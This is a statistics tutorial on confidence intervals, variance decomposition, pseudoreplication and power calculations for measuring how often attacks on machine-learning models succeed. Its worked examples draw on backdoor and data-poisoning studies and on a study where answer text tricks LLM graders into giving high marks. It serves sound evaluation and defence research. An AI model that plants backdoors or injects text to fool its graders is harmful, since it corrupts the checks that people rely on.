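The **Wilson interval** contains every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from $p$ itself and not from $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

When every trial succeeds, $\hat{p} = 1$. Squaring both sides and dividing by $1-p$ leaves $1-p \le z^2p/N$, so

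$$p \ge \frac{N}{N+z^2} = \frac{50}{53.84} \approx 92.9\%.$$

The upper end is 100%. For any other result, solving the same inequality gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}.$$

The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate is. For 92 successes in 100 trials, the centre is 90.4%, so the interval extends further below 92% than above it.

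The **Clopper-Pearson interval** uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low would have that probability. Fifty successes in a row have probability $p^{50}$, so the lower end solves

$$p^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 92.9\%.$$

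The upper end is again 100%, because no possible rate is too high to fit 50 successes out of 50.

The **Beta-posterior interval** is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the experiment. The usual prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the plausibility of each rate $p$ is proportional to $p^S(1-p)^F$, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$. With 50 successes and no failures, the probability that the true rate is below $x$ is $x^{51}$. Setting this probability to 0.025 and 0.975 gives a 95% interval from 93.0% to 99.95%.

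This interval excludes 100% only because it cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. Cutting all 5% from the lower end gives 94.3% to 100%, which makes more sense after a perfect result. A Bayesian interval is also easier to interpret than a confidence interval. If one accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it.

All three methods give a lower end of about 93%. The benchmark's 100.00 ± 7.07% has about the same lower end, but only because there happen to be 50 trials. For 100 successes in 100 trials, the lower end would be 95.0% under the benchmark's rule and 96.3% under the Wilson interval.

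### The rule of three

When something never happens in $N$ trials, a quick upper bound on its true rate is $3/N$. To see why, let $r$ be the rate at which zero events in $N$ trials would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-r)^N = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $N\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, so $r \approx 3/N$. An attack that never failed in 50 trials therefore has a failure rate of at most about 6%, or a success rate of at least about 94%. This bound is a little tighter than the Clopper-Pearson one because it puts the whole 5% on one side. With 2.5% on that side, the bound would be $3.7/N$.

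The rule of three is most useful for attacks that seem not to work at all. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, four attacks never succeeded in 100 trials against a ResNet-18 network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but each could still have a success rate of up to 3%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, three attacks never succeeded in 25 trials against a victim trained from scratch. With so few trials, the upper bound is 12% (11.3% without the approximation). An attack that works one time in 20 would still fail in all 25 trials about 28% of the time.

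### Which interval should one use?

Statisticians agree that the textbook interval is poor but disagree about what should replace it. Brown and colleagues want an interval that contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, even if it does so slightly less often for some rates. For up to 40 trials, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a prior that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it is wider than necessary and often contains the true rate much more than 95% of the time.

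For more than 40 trials, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval because it is easy to remember. Its simplest form adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. This form is less suitable for very successful attacks. For 50 successes in 50 trials, it gives 91.3% to 101.3%, which extends past 100% as the benchmark's error bars do.

Some of the statisticians who commented on the paper in the same journal issue objected to its priorities. George Casella argued that a 95% interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta agreed that too much coverage is better than too little. They recommended computer-generated intervals rather than the Clopper-Pearson interval, because these keep its guarantee and are usually shorter. With 25 trials, one of these intervals is on average shorter than even the Wilson interval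 when the true rate is below 10% or above 90%.

The Wilson interval can miss the true success rate too often when an attack almost always succeeds. If the true rate is 99.65%, there is about a 16% chance of at least one failure in 50 trials. Even one failure puts the interval's upper end at 99.64%, just below the true rate, so the interval misses about 16% of the time instead of 5%. Brown and colleagues describe a correction that widens the interval when there are only one or two failures.

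The extra width of the Clopper-Pearson interval is often acceptable. For 92 successes in 100 trials, it runs from 84.8% to 96.5%, less than one percentage point wider than the Wilson interval. It is a sensible choice for a claim that has to be cautious, such as that a defence keeps an attack's success rate below 5%. The Wilson interval is good enough for ordinary error bars.

### Tests on small language model evaluations

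Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods in simulations of language model benchmarks, where each question counts as one trial. For each of 80,000 simulated datasets, they drew a true success rate at random between 0% and 100%, generated results for 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and checked whether each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. This is an average over all possible rates, and coverage is lower for some of them, such as the 90% for a true rate of 92%.

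The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also performed poorly. It draws new datasets at random from the observed results and measures how much the success rate varies between them. If all 50 trials succeeded, every new dataset also contains 50 successes, so the bootstrap gives an error bar of zero.

The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should at every dataset size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They agree that the Clopper-Pearson interval is too wide. The simulation somewhat favours the Beta-posterior interval because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that this interval uses as its prior. When the true rates came from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small datasets, but this improved quickly with more data.

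They accept that the textbook interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Their full title includes "few hundred", but they don't propose an exact threshold because the number needed depends on the situation. There is little reason to look for a threshold, since the better methods take a fraction of a second to compute.

### All of these methods assume independent trials

Every interval in this section assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Targets can differ in difficulty if each trial draws a new one at random, because every trial then has the same chance of success before the draw. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues largely meets these assumptions, but its baseline trials for feature collision share ten pre-trained models. The error bar therefore applies to attacks on those ten models and may be too narrow for attacks on new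 ones.

The formulas fail when several trials share a target. Suppose a team crafts ten poisoned datasets, each for a different target, and trains eight networks on each. If the target alone determines whether the attack works, all eight networks trained on a dataset have the same outcome, so the 80 trainings provide no more information than ten would, one per dataset. The true standard error is then √8, or about 2.8, times the one that the formula gives for 80 independent trials.

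## Why can more test inputs not replace more training runs?

More test inputs give a more precise success rate for one model, but they don't show how much the rate might differ for a model from another training run. Suppose a team trains one backdoored model, tests it on 1,000 triggered images and measures an attack success rate of 82%. The formula for a proportion gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Souri and colleagues found almost the same mean success rate for Sleeper Agent, with a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. Testing on a million images would reduce the standard error to about 0.04 points but would not reduce the variation between runs.

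The standard error over the 24 Sleeper Agent runs was 5.80 points. If Souri and colleagues had pooled all the test results, with 1,000 images per model, the standard error formula for a proportion would have given 0.25 points. By the same formula, a standard error of 5.80 points corresponds to about 44 independent trials. The 24,000 test results therefore estimate the attack's average success rate about as precisely as 44 single tests would, each on a newly trained model with a new trigger and class pair.

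### How each level adds to the variance

Suppose researchers draw $T$ triggers, train $S$ models with each trigger and test every model on $n$ triggered inputs. Let $y_{tsi}$ be 1 if the attack succeeds on input $i$ against model $s$ trained with trigger $t$, and 0 if it fails. Each result has four parts:

$$y_{tsi} = \mu + a_t + b_{ts} + e_{tsi}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all triggers and training runs, $a_t$ is the effect of the trigger, $b_{ts}$ is the effect of the particular training run, and $e_{tsi}$ is the remaining noise for a single input. The last three terms have mean zero and variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, respectively.

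The overall average contains $T$ trigger effects, $TS$ training effects and $TSn$ input-level terms. An average of $k$ independent terms has a variance $k$ times smaller than that of a single term, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{TS} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TSn}.$$

The number of test inputs, $n$, appears only in the last term, so increasing it doesn't reduce the first two. Training more models with the same triggers reduces the second and third terms but not the first. The formula requires independent draws, but the effects don't have to follow a bell curve.

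As an invented example, take a mean ASR of 82%, a standard deviation of 25 points between triggers and one of 10 points between trainings with the same trigger. A result that is either 0 or 1 has a total variance of 0.82 × 0.18, which is 1,476 in squared percentage points. Triggers account for 625 of this and trainings for 100, which leaves 751 for the inputs. With 20 triggers and one model per trigger, the standard error depends on the number of test images as follows:

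| Test images per model | Total test images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 6.0 |

Testing ten images per model is almost as good as testing 1,000. A single model gives a standard error of about 27 points even with a million images, so testing 20 models on one image each is far more informative. In that case, the formula gives the same standard error as for a proportion with 20 trials. This is why Schwarzschild and colleagues could score backdoors on one triggered image per run and still get a valid standard error.

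### When all runs share the same test inputs

The last term in the formula assumes that every model gets its own random test inputs. In practice, researchers nearly always test all their models on the same ones. If those inputs happen to be easy to attack, every run looks too successful, and more runs won't correct this. Splitting off an effect for each input, with variance $\sigma_I^2$, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{TS} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TSn},$$

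where $\sigma_e^2$ now covers only the noise that the input effect doesn't explain. The new term is usually tiny for image classifiers. If input difficulty made up 250 of the 751 in the example, 1,000 shared images would add only 0.25 to a variance of about 36. With 60 shared inputs, it would add about 4 and raise the standard error from 6.0 to 6.4 points. It can matter much more for jailbreaks, where benchmarks often have only 50 or 100 requests and the model's weights don't change. Someone who only wants to know the ASR on that fixed benchmark can leave the term out.

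For a jailbreak on a finished model, sampling more answers to the same requests has the same limitation as adding test images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works this out for language model benchmarks. If a model gives $K$ answers to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the mean score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n},$$

where $x$ is the expected score on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single answers to question $i$. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain.

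Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely answer, doesn't solve the problem either. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, every question with a success chance above 50% then scores 1 and every other question scores 0. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of one sampled answer per question. The sampling noise has become variance between questions, which repeated answers can't average out. Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score.

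### How to divide 20 trainings between triggers and seeds

Suppose a team can afford to train 20 models. With the same standard deviations of 25 and 10 points, and ignoring the small contribution of the test images, the options are:

| Triggers | Seeds per trigger | Variance of the mean | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 625 + 5 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 156.25 + 5 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 62.5 + 5 | 8.2 |
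| 20 | 1 | 31.25 + 5 | 6.0 |

Every option averages over 20 trainings, so the training part is always 100 / 20 = 5 and only the trigger part changes. Using a new trigger for each training also means using a new seed, so this option gives the smallest standard error whenever triggers differ at all.

It may not be the cheapest option if each trigger takes a lot of preparation. Suppose that preparing a trigger and its poisons costs $c$ times as much as training one victim model. A trigger with one seed costs $c+1$ and contributes a result with variance 725, while a trigger with two seeds costs $c+2$ and contributes an average with variance 675. For a fixed budget, the variance of the overall mean is proportional to the cost per trigger times the variance per trigger. The second seed is therefore worth its cost only if

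$$675\,(c+2) < 725\,(c+1), \quad\text{that is, if } c > 12.5.$$

Sleeper Agent takes a lot of compute to prepare, but probably not that much. On CIFAR-10, the attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's model once and retrains it four times, with 40 passes through the data each time. That makes 200 passes, compared with 80 for the victim's model, so $c$ is about 2.5 plus the compute for 250 rounds of adjusting the poisoned images.

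Training with 20 triggers and one seed each doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the training. The team would see a standard deviation of about 27 points between runs, but the triggers could be responsible for all of it or none. This matters for security because an attacker can look for a better trigger if triggers cause the variation, but usually can't control the victim's training.

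A compromise is to draw 16 triggers and train a second model for four of them. The standard error rises only from 6.0 to 6.7 points if every trigger has equal weight, and the four pairs of models give a rough estimate of the variation due to training.

If the question concerns only the triggers in the study, the standard error does not include the variance between triggers. With four triggers and five seeds each, it is then √5, or about 2.2 points, instead of the 12.7 points that apply to the attack method with any trigger.

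### Beetles, leaf bags and pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were separate experiments. One of his examples compares how fast maple leaves decompose at two depths in a lake. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A statistical test on the 16 bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the units of the experiment. In a backdoor experiment, the trained model corresponds to the location and the test images to the bags.

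In another example, he calculated how often the mistake leads to a false conclusion. A field has 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, counts the beetles in several samples from each half and tests for a difference at the 5% level. With three samples per half, the researcher wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time. The rate is 16% with 30 samples, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. If the researcher instead assigns small plots at random to be sprayed or left alone, the rate stays at 5% for any number of plots.

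Suppose we train two models with the same attack and the same trigger, and the attack success rate varies across training runs with a mean of 82% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we treat 1,000 test images per model as independent trials of the attack, a test will find a significant difference about 80% of the time. The two models do differ, but the difference comes from randomness in training, since the attack is the same.

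Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. His *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993) distinguished simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication. A team commits simple pseudoreplication if it tests a single model on many images and draws conclusions about the attack. It commits sacrificial pseudoreplication if it trains several models but pools all their test images, which is more wasteful because it discards the information about how the models differ.

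He accepted experiments with a single unit when replication is very expensive, but objected to statistical tests that make them look more rigorous than they are. A developer who can afford to pretrain only one large poisoned model can still report its ASR, with an interval that applies only to that model. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, rejects the whole concern and attributes it to misunderstandings about randomisation and statistical independence, among other things. But the false positives in the beetle example follow from the arithmetic, regardless of what the mistake is called.

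### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had a similar argument about words a decade before Hurlbert's paper. Suppose an experiment tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 20 nouns and 20 verbs. With enough participants, even a small difference becomes statistically significant. But the 20 nouns may just happen to be easy, and more participants won't change that. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised researchers for treating their words as a fixed set, as if no others existed, and then drawing conclusions about language in general. Researchers can make the same mistake when they test four triggers on hundreds of images and draw conclusions about triggers in general.

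Clark's solution was to treat both participants and words as random samples. Let $F_1$ be the usual test statistic when one averages over words and compares participants, and $F_2$ the one when one averages over participants and compares words. A larger value means stronger evidence of an effect. He combined them into

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2},$$

which is always smaller than either of the two. If both are 6, the combined value is only 3.

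Forster and Dickinson tested this with simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. But $\min F'$ was very conservative when the words differed little, so it would often miss real effects.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that researchers had misunderstood the problem Clark raised, and questioned whether the correction was always necessary. Schuurman (2011) summarises their position in seminar slides. Clark's criticism assumes that researchers draw the words for each condition independently at random. In practice, they often match the words for properties such as length, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition. If they do this carefully, the difference between conditions no longer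 depends much on which words they picked, and $F_1$ is enough. Otherwise, they should use $\min F'$. The common practice of requiring both $F_1$ and $F_2$ to be significant is not justified in either case. In one example from the slides, $F_1$ was significant and $F_2$ nearly so, but $\min F'$ gave a p-value of 0.195.

This reply applies to comparisons of two attacks on the same triggers, where much of the variation between triggers cancels out. It doesn't help with the ASR of a single attack, because there is no second attack to compare it with. Even in a comparison, the cancellation is incomplete if one attack works better with some triggers and the other attack works better with others.

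### Reducing each run to one number

The simplest remedy is to calculate one ASR per model, average the ASRs of models that share a trigger, and calculate the standard error from those averages alone. Geiping and colleagues did this, averaging eight trainings within each of ten poisoning settings. The resulting standard error includes the variation from triggers, trainings and separate test inputs. It omits only the effect of shared test inputs, which moves all the averages in the same direction.

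Hurlbert also recommends using one mean per experimental unit. He warns that more elaborate analyses are no better at detecting an effect and easier to get wrong. Taking several measurements per unit is still useful because it makes each mean more precise.

No method can make up for a small number of triggers. With four trigger averages, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side of the mean, so a standard error of 12.7 points gives ± 40 points. With 20 triggers, the multiplier is 2.09 and the interval is ± 13 points. The interval is wider with four triggers because both the standard error and the multiplier are larger.

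### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors let researchers keep every test result in the analysis while allowing for results that belong together. Miller recommends them for benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. To calculate one, take the distance of every score from the overall mean, with a minus sign for scores below it, and add up these distances within each cluster. If the total for cluster $c$ is $D_c$ and there are $N$ scores altogether, Miller's formula is, apart from a negligible correction,

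$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

If the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If all scores in a cluster are identical, the cluster counts as one observation. If the scores are unrelated, the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

Miller tested the correction on results from Anthropic's models. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. *evalci* (2026), a software package that builds on Miller's methods, attributes the threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question. But that increase, on DROP, came from different questions about the same passage,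 so it doesn't show how much repeated answers matter.

Miller's clusters are groups of questions, but the formula also works for groups of training runs. The cluster should be the highest level that the researchers drew at random, which is the trigger in the design with four triggers and five seeds each. Clustering by model would give a standard error of about 5 points on average, rather than the correct 12.7, because it treats the five models with the same trigger as independent.

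With few clusters, the formula gives a standard error that is too small. If all clusters are the same size, the result is almost exactly $\sqrt{(T-1)/T}$ times the standard error calculated from the cluster averages, which makes it 13% too small for four triggers. Software often makes the interval narrower still by using the multiplier 1.96, which is only right for many clusters. If the trigger averages follow a bell curve, the resulting "95%" interval contains the true mean about 81% of the time with four triggers and about 93% of the time with 20.

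### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

Researchers can also estimate all the parts of the variance at once. A mixed-effects logistic regression describes the probability of success $p_{tsi}$ as

$$\ln\frac{p_{tsi}}{1-p_{tsi}} = \beta + u_t + v_{ts} + w_i,$$

with a random effect for the trigger, one for the training and one for the test input. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a success rate below 0% or above 100%. It can handle unequal numbers of seeds per trigger and test inputs that all runs share. Linguists now often use models of this kind for the problem that Clark described.

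Converting the constant $\beta$ in such a model into a percentage gives the success rate of an attack with typical values of all the random effects, not the mean ASR. Suppose $\beta$ corresponds to 90%, the log-odds vary between triggers with a standard deviation of 2, and the other effects are negligible. The mean ASR is then only about 80%, because a bad trigger can lower the success rate by much more than a good one can raise it. Computing the mean ASR requires averaging the predicted probabilities over the random effects.

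These models usually assume that the random effects follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes an attack that works almost perfectly with some triggers and not at all with others. Four or five triggers are too few to check this assumption. With so few, the software may even estimate the variance between triggers as zero, which makes the interval much too narrow.

A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the same equation but adds a prior for each standard deviation. It averages over all plausible values instead of using a single estimate, so it doesn't treat the variation between triggers as zero just because zero fits best. The prior can also rule out impossible values. If four triggers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the textbook 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 14 to 93 points, but a success rate can't have a standard deviation above 50 points. With so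 few triggers, the result will depend noticeably on the prior, so a team should repeat the analysis with a second reasonable prior and report both results.

### Resampling runs and test items together

The nested bootstrap avoids most assumptions about the shape of the variation. It resamples the runs with replacement, then the test inputs. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) used it in an experiment on language models that grade other models' answers.

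An answer can contain text that tricks the grader into giving a high mark. Developers train many models to trust tool output, such as web search results, less than a user's instructions. Gros and Gleave therefore expected attacks to work less often if the grader received the answer as the output of a pretend tool. They tested this on seven models and three grading tasks.

Three attacking models ran six searches each, with a different seed for each search, giving 18 separate searches for every combination of model, task and prompt format. In each search, the attacking model had seven turns to find a text that fooled the grader on 20 items. The best text from each search was then tested on 60 new items. The results varied a lot between searches, with some finding a very successful attack and others finding nothing.

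To calculate an interval, they repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

1. For each attacking model, draw six of its six searches with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 of the 60 test items with replacement, and use the same items for both prompt formats.
3. Recalculate the ASR of each search and the difference between the mean ASRs of the two formats.

The middle 95% of the 10,000 differences form the interval. All searches share the redrawn items, so the interval includes the effect of shared test inputs, which a standard error based on run averages would leave out.

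On a task of marking maths answers, the mean ASR against GPT-5.4 was 28% with an ordinary prompt and 60% with the pretend tool. The standard deviations between searches were 36 and 39 points. The difference in means was 31.6 points, with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9. If Gros and Gleave had treated the 1,080 test results per format (18 searches with 60 items each) as independent, the interval would have run from about 28 to 36 points, less than a quarter as wide. More test items would hardly have made the estimate more precise. For the ordinary prompt, using 6,000 items instead of 60 would reduce the part of the standard error due to the searches and their separate item noise from about 8.5 to 8.4 points.

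Contrary to expectations, the pretend tool often made attacks more successful. Of 60 comparisons, 29 had an interval entirely above zero, one had an interval entirely below zero, and 30 were inconclusive. In another comparison, with GPT-5.4 on the maths task, the prompt included a warning not to trust the answer. The attack success rate was 2% without the pretend tool and 63% with it.

Gros and Gleave also report the 75th percentile of the searches, to reflect an attacker who tries several times. For GPT-5.4 on the maths task, the difference in this percentile between the ordinary prompt and the pretend tool was 53.8 points, with an interval from 7.1 to 84.2. This interval is about twice as wide as the one for the mean, because the 75th percentile of 18 searches depends on only a few of them.

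The bootstrap also underestimates the standard error when samples are small, for the same reason that the clustered formula does with few clusters. The estimate is about 9% too small on average when resampling six searches, and it would be 13% too small with four triggers. With one trigger, there would be nothing to resample at that level.

Gros and Gleave always kept the same three attacking models, and they state that their intervals apply only to those three. Clark's distinction applies here too, since a fourth attacking model might find better attacks. Three models are too few to estimate how much attacking models differ.

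The intervals also depend on the rule for reading the grader's mark. On a task with marks from 1 to 10, the standard software took the first mark that appeared in the grader's output, even if the grader was only quoting the attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an ordinary prompt, this gave an ASR of 81%. When Gros and Gleave repeated the searches and took the last mark instead, the ASR was 1%. Resampling the original searches and items could not have revealed this problem, because the software applied the same rule to all of them.

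## How many runs are needed to say that one attack or defence beats another?

If each trial either succeeds or fails, telling a success rate of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 independent trials per attack. Detecting a gap of 50 points takes fewer than 20. Using the same triggers and targets for both methods can reduce these numbers a lot, but only if the methods tend to do well on the same ones. The comparison also assumes that the two success rates measure the same thing.

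### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose attack A succeeds with probability $p_A$, attack B succeeds with probability $p_B$, and each gets $n$ independent trials. The variances of independent rates add up even when one subtracts the rates, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

If two attacks succeed in 70% and 80% of 100 trials each, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points. A 95% interval extends about 12 points to either side of the observed 10-point gap, from −2 to 22, so the attack that scored lower might be the better one.

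The usual test declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good attacks will cross that line by luck 5% of the time. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve centred there lies above 1.96. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.37}{0.10^2} \approx 290.$$

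With 100 trials each, the power to detect a real 10-point difference is only 38%, so a team would miss the difference more often than find it.

If each run produces its own ASR, the variance between runs takes the place of $p(1-p)$. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this version to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. With a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs about 99. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. (The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers. An ordinary t-test needs 17 seeds instead of 16.)

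Backdoor attacks can vary much more than that. With Sleeper Agent's standard deviation of 28 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two such attacks would take about 120 runs of each. Souri and colleagues' 24 runs would be enough only to detect a difference of about 23 points. Two of the defences they tested left mean success rates of 15.17% (activation clustering) and 13.14% (differentially private training). If those results also come from 24 runs each, detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 2,000 runs per defence. A handful of runs would be enough for an attack whose ASR varies by less than half a point between seeds.

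### Estimating the spread from a pilot study

The formula needs a standard deviation, which usually comes from a few preliminary runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works through an example with two learning algorithms that control a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant. The paper calculates that if the true gap was as large as the observed one, a test with five seeds per algorithm had a 51% chance of missing it, and one with ten had a 19% chance. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. For a two-sided test, the same calculation gives about 68% and 31%.

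Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Colas and colleagues show that the estimate can easily be 40% too low, in which case a team might plan for seven runs per algorithm when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final number somewhat above the calculated one. Twenty pilot runs may take more compute than the experiment itself, so for attacks it is often more practical to take the standard deviation from similar published experiments. The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. The gap observed in a pilot study is noisy, and a pilot that overestimates it would lead to a main study that is too small.

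### Pairing

In a paired design, both methods face the same triggers or targets, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. If the results have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the mean difference over $n$ pairs has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing. It is large when a trigger that suits one attack also suits the other, and zero when the results are uncorrelated. If triggers that suit one attack tend to work poorly with the other, $\rho$ is negative and pairing increases the variance.

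The table shows how many pairs are needed to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power, using the invented standard deviations from the previous section (25 points between triggers and 10 points between trainings). The trainings are independent in every row.

| Correlation between the two attacks' trigger effects | Variance of one difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same triggers help both, equally) | 200 | 16 |
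| 0.5 | 825 | 65 |
| 0 (no better than separate triggers) | 1,450 | 114 |
| −0.5 | 2,075 | 163 |

Pairing should therefore help most when comparing two versions of the same attack, and may do little for two attacks that work in different ways. It also suits defences, because a team can craft one poisoned dataset and test every defence on it. This also saves the team from crafting new poisons for each defence.

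Sharing the training seed as well probably adds little, because the results of training on different poisons can vary independently even with the same seed. If the correlation is zero, pairing makes the comparison slightly less precise when there are few runs, because it leaves fewer numbers for estimating the spread. For five pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five.

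Geiping and colleagues reran every method with the same seeds and therefore on the same ten targets. On a small network, their attack succeeded 86.25% of the time (standard error 9.43 points) and the rival Bullseye Polytope objective 78.75% (standard error 7.66 points). If the results are not paired by target, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of 12.1 points and could easily be due to chance. Pairing would make the difference significant only if the correlation between the two sets of results was above about 0.95, which is unlikely when each target's rate comes from just eight trainings. On a larger network, the rates were 90% and 3.75%, a difference that is clear without pairing.

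A reader can't calculate the correlation from two means and two standard errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that existing evaluations of targeted poisoning report average success rates over randomly selected targets. These averages don't show which targets each attack succeeded on, so nobody can later pair one attack's results with another's by target.

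### Does the result hold for other seeds?

A paired comparison only covers what varied between the pairs. If a team draws 20 triggers at random and tests both attacks on each, the spread of the 20 differences indicates how the comparison would turn out for other triggers. If it uses one trigger and 20 training seeds, the interval may be very narrow, but another trigger might reverse the result.

As the previous section explained, averaging over runs that share a trigger can't remove the trigger's effect, and the same is true of any other random choice that stays fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much this matters on five ordinary machine learning tasks. When they redrew only the initial weights, 100 runs gave an estimate no more precise than about two runs with everything redrawn. When they redrew everything except the search for good training settings, 100 runs were as precise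 as somewhere between two and 100 runs with everything redrawn, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search each time.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, calls two common habits risky: fixing a single seed so that others can replicate a result, and comparing methods on distributions of scores produced by varying only the seed. Both leave out variation that readers would want to know about. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined had at least one of these habits.

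### Which test fits which data?

The choice of test depends on whether the two methods share triggers or targets, and on whether each run produces a yes-or-no result or a percentage. The last column shows the smallest two-sided p-value the test can produce with five runs per method. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good.

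| Data | Test | Smallest p with five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trials, success or failure | Fisher's exact test | 0.008 |
| Same targets, success or failure | McNemar's exact test | 0.0625 |
| Separate runs, one ASR each | Permutation test | 0.008 |
| Same triggers, one ASR per run | Sign-flip test | 0.0625 |

**Fisher's exact test** holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often a random division of them between the two methods would be at least as uneven as the one observed. Suppose attack A succeeds in nine of ten trials and attack B in four of ten. There are 77,520 ways to place 13 successes among 20 trials, and 2,220 of them give A nine or ten. That is 2.9%, or 5.7% counting equally uneven results in B's favour, so even 90% against 40% is not quite significant at the 5% level with ten trials each. The test requires independent trials, so it is not valid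 when the trials are thousands of test images from two trained models.

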